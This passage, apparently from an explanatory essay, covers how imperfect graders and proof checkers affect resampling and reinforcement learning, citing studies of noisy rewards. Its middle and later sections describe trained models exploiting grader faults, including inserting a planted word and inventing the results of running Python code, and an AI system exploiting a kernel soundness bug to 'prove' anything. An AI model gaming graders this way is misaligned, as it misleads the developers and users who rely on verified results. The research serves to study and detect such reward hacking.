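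**Repeated attempts.** People often have a model try again until something passes. In the first example, this doesn't raise the probability that an accepted proof is valid above 0.91, because every acceptance comes from the same mixture of valid and invalid proofs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling occurs in practice. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in a set of small coding tasks, used the original tests as the checker, and found the false acceptances with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited tries, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

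The models are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. When Stroebl and colleagues also applied a penalty for each false acceptance, the best number of attempts was often below 10. An acceptance on the 10,000th attempt is less trustworthy than one on the first, because a task that needs many attempts is usually hard, and only a small share of attempts at a hard task are valid.

In the worst case, the statement is false and every attempt is invalid. If the checker accepts one invalid proof in 10,000, and each attempt is an independent chance, the probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts passes is

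1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

Keeping this below 1% would take a false-acceptance rate of about one in a million.

An AI agent may call a CAS many times and use each result in the next step. If each of 1,000 calls is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, all of them are right with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. The 99.9% is only an illustration, because the comparison with a reference library doesn't give an error rate per call, and most of the failures it found were not bugs. Checking a certificate for each answer helps a lot. If the check catches 99% of errors, an undetected error occurs once in 100,000 calls, and the whole chain is right with probability 0.99.

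As with two computer algebra systems, two proof checkers that each accept one in 1,000 invalid proofs will both accept only one in a million if their errors are independent. If a shared fault causes a tenth of each checker's errors, both will accept about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

Graders' errors are often correlated. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, cites a study in which a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Xin also examined nearly 25,000 groups in which one grader marked eight answers to the same question, and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight answers with that correlation carry as much information about the grader's errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. Part of the correlation may arise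 because some questions are harder than others, but Xin didn't measure that effect separately.

### Training with random errors

A grader can be wrong quite often and still train a model well, provided that its errors are random. Call a model at one stage of training a policy, and let r be the share of its answers that are correct. The correct ones pass with probability 1 − b and the others with probability a, so the average reward is

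r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a = a + (1 − a − b)r.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this is 0.1 + 0.7r. A policy that is right 40% of the time earns 0.38, and one right 60% of the time earns 0.52. The better policy still earns more, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. Any two policies keep their order as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, all policies earn the same, and if it is more than 1, worse policies earn more.

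Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled mathematically how random marking errors affect training over time. In their model, when a + b is below 1, the errors slow learning but don't change the final result. Learning stops when a + b equals 1, and performance gets worse when it is above 1. They tested this by training a small model to write Python programs, with random errors added to the marks, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

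Real training runs have a limited length, however, and those with noisy graders often end with lower scores. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments by Rad and colleagues, the score was 20.8 without added errors. With a + b at 0.7, it was 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The factor 1 − a − b was 0.3 both times, so it can't explain why false acceptances did more harm. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that in a similar test on school-level word problems, having the model write more answers per question did not close the gap.

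The way random errors are grouped also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 programming problems and reversed some of the test results at random. When they reversed a whole group's results together, at rates of up to 20%, the model's later scores stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached without errors. At 20%, however, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

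With 10% of grades reversed, the best score was 89.1% when whole groups of answers were reversed together and 86.4% when answers were reversed individually. The average reward is the same in both cases. Reversing a whole group trains the model in exactly the wrong direction, but this happens to only one group in ten, so the average training signal is still in the right direction and 80% as strong. Reversing individual grades distorts the comparisons between answers within a group.

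Xin's correlation of 0.53 suggests that real grading errors also come in groups, but that is only partly reassuring. Plesner and colleagues chose new errors at random each time a question came up, whereas a rule-based grader that mishandles a question will mishandle it every time. When Plesner and colleagues used AI models as graders, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% when the tests were used directly.

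If the error rates are known, a training program can correct for them. Solving the formula for r gives

r = (average reward − a)/(1 − a − b),

and an average reward of 0.38 in the earlier example becomes 0.40 again. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses this idea, first estimating how often the grader gives a wrong reward and then removing the bias from the training signal. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at up to 6.7 points on mathematics. The correction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing and every correct answer the same chance of failing.

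Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that this is not how rule-based graders fail. They studied wrong reference answers, which cause the same wrong marks every time a question comes up. Earlier researchers had trained a model entirely on reference answers they believed to be incorrect, and it had still improved substantially. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were correct, so the experiment had not tested training on incorrect answers alone. The correct answers had been wrongly rejected because the answer key listed only one of several right answers or because a grader failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

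Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and repeated the training on 12,769 problems. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct reference answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. A correction for known error rates, tested with half of the reference answers wrong, didn't recover the loss. The wrong reference answers came from the same model before training, so the grader rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make.

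### Training with errors that a model can learn

The formula a + (1 − a − b)r treats a as fixed, but a changes as the model changes if the grader's errors depend on what the model writes. Suppose a grader accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, and an untrained model writes the phrase in one wrong answer out of 1,000. Measuring the grader before training would give a false-acceptance rate of 0.1%. A policy that is right 60% of the time and never uses the phrase earns an average reward of 0.6, while one that is always wrong and always uses the phrase earns 1. Training favors the second policy, although the formula with the measured rate gives it a reward of only 0.001.

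Answers with the phrase get above-average marks, so training makes them more common, even if nobody intends this and the model doesn't know that the grader is faulty. If each round of training doubled the odds of the phrase appearing, it would go from one answer in 1,000 to half of all answers in about ten rounds.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting faults in an otherwise perfect grader. The task was arithmetic, with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They compared the following errors:

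- **Random errors.** At moderate rates these slowed training but had little effect on the final score.
- **Rejecting correct answers in a common format.** This also caused only a delay, because the model learned to use another format.
- **Accepting near misses.** The model improved at first and then stopped. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so there was little left to learn from.
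- **Accepting any answer that contains a chosen word.** The result depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions, and Gupta and Joshi give its final score as 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader. With "python", the score fell to 0.6%, because the model began to write out Python code and invent the result of running it.

The near-miss fault is the same kind of error as the SymPy-based grader's tolerance, which accepts 10,001 for 10,000. Xin did not train any models with that grader, so the tolerance's effect on training is unknown. It would affect only answers with large numbers, and might do little harm on most question sets.

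A grader's error rate before training poorly predicted how much it would harm training. In one comparison, a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides. Yet training collapsed with the one-sided grader and only levelled off with the other. Presumably, the model could score well with the one-sided grader by always aiming to that side, and this moved its answers away from the right one.

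Outside such experiments, trained models have sometimes exploited faults in their graders. Huang and colleagues saw this with an AI grader they had trained specially for the job. Among answers that the rule-based grader had rejected, the training raised the share of correct ones the AI grader recognised from 49% to 62%, and it also accepted fewer wrong answers. When this grader was used to train a model, its rewards matched GPT-4o's judgement for about the first 450 rounds. Then the grader's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell, and the model's accuracy collapsed. The model's best score was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when it was trained with the original, less accurate grader. Graders that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were generally harder to fool.

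Not every systematic fault leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked three base models trained with ordinary programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Wrong programs kept passing, but their share didn't grow in any of the models. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. The model must hit on the fault by chance often enough, and exploiting it must earn more reward than solving the problem. For example, Egashira and colleagues found that a planted word did not spread when it earned a reward only half the time.

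To catch this, a developer can have a second grader, not used in training, mark a sample of answers as the model changes. If the first grader's marks rise and the second's don't, the model has probably learned what the first grader rewards instead of getting better at mathematics. Huang and colleagues found the problem this way, using GPT-4o as the second grader. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

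### What changes when the checker is a kernel

A kernel is deterministic, so it gives the same verdict on the same proof every time unless the hardware fails or the kernel hits a time or memory limit. Several of the assumptions behind the calculations about attempts, chains and pairs of checkers therefore do not hold, because those calculations treat errors as random.

Bayes' rule still applies, but the false-acceptance rate now depends on the author as well as the kernel, because it is the share of that author's invalid proofs that trigger a fault. The rate may be practically zero for a mathematician who makes honest slips, but it is 100% for someone who has found a soundness bug and wants to use it. A rate measured on one author's proofs therefore may not hold for another's.

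The figure of 63% for 10,000 attempts assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. But a kernel that rejects an invalid proof once will reject the same proof all 10,000 times. Varied attempts may also all miss the fault, or there may be no fault to find. But once one attempt finds a fault, every later attempt can use it. A better measure of the risk is the probability that the kernel has a fault the AI system can find. If that probability is 1%, the probability of a false acceptance stays at or below 1% however many attempts the system makes. This is much lower than 63%, but all the theorems share the same risk. If the fault exists, the system could use it to "prove" anything, so a hundred accepted theorems would give no more protection than one.

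Multiplying probabilities along a chain also gives misleading results. Levent Alpöge's original proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17,374,215 lines. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that the kernel missed, the probability that the whole proof is right would be about 3 in 100 million. This is no reason to doubt the proof, because errors that the kernel misses aren't independent. The kernel uses the same few rules throughout, so if it applies them correctly, it does so on every line. A long proof combines the rules in more ways and so has more chances to trigger a rare fault, but the risk doesn't grow with every line as it would with random errors.

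Nor can we simply multiply two kernels' false-acceptance rates, because one file can exploit a different fault in each, as in the Collatz case.

Proof checkers can accept false proofs, as the soundness bugs of 2026 show, although Stroebl and colleagues treated them as free of false acceptances. When Lean serves as a grader, however, wrong formal statements are probably a more common problem than kernel bugs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean test sets that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were trivially true, which raised AI systems' scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowered them. They also cite a grader that translates an AI system's answer into Lean and then tries to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, and even a perfect kernel would not prevent translation errors.

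After developers fix a kernel, people can recheck the stored proofs, but correcting a grader doesn't undo earlier training. In the experiment with planted words, Egashira and colleagues had a perfect grader take over at regular intervals. This grader had to score every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept writing the planted word.
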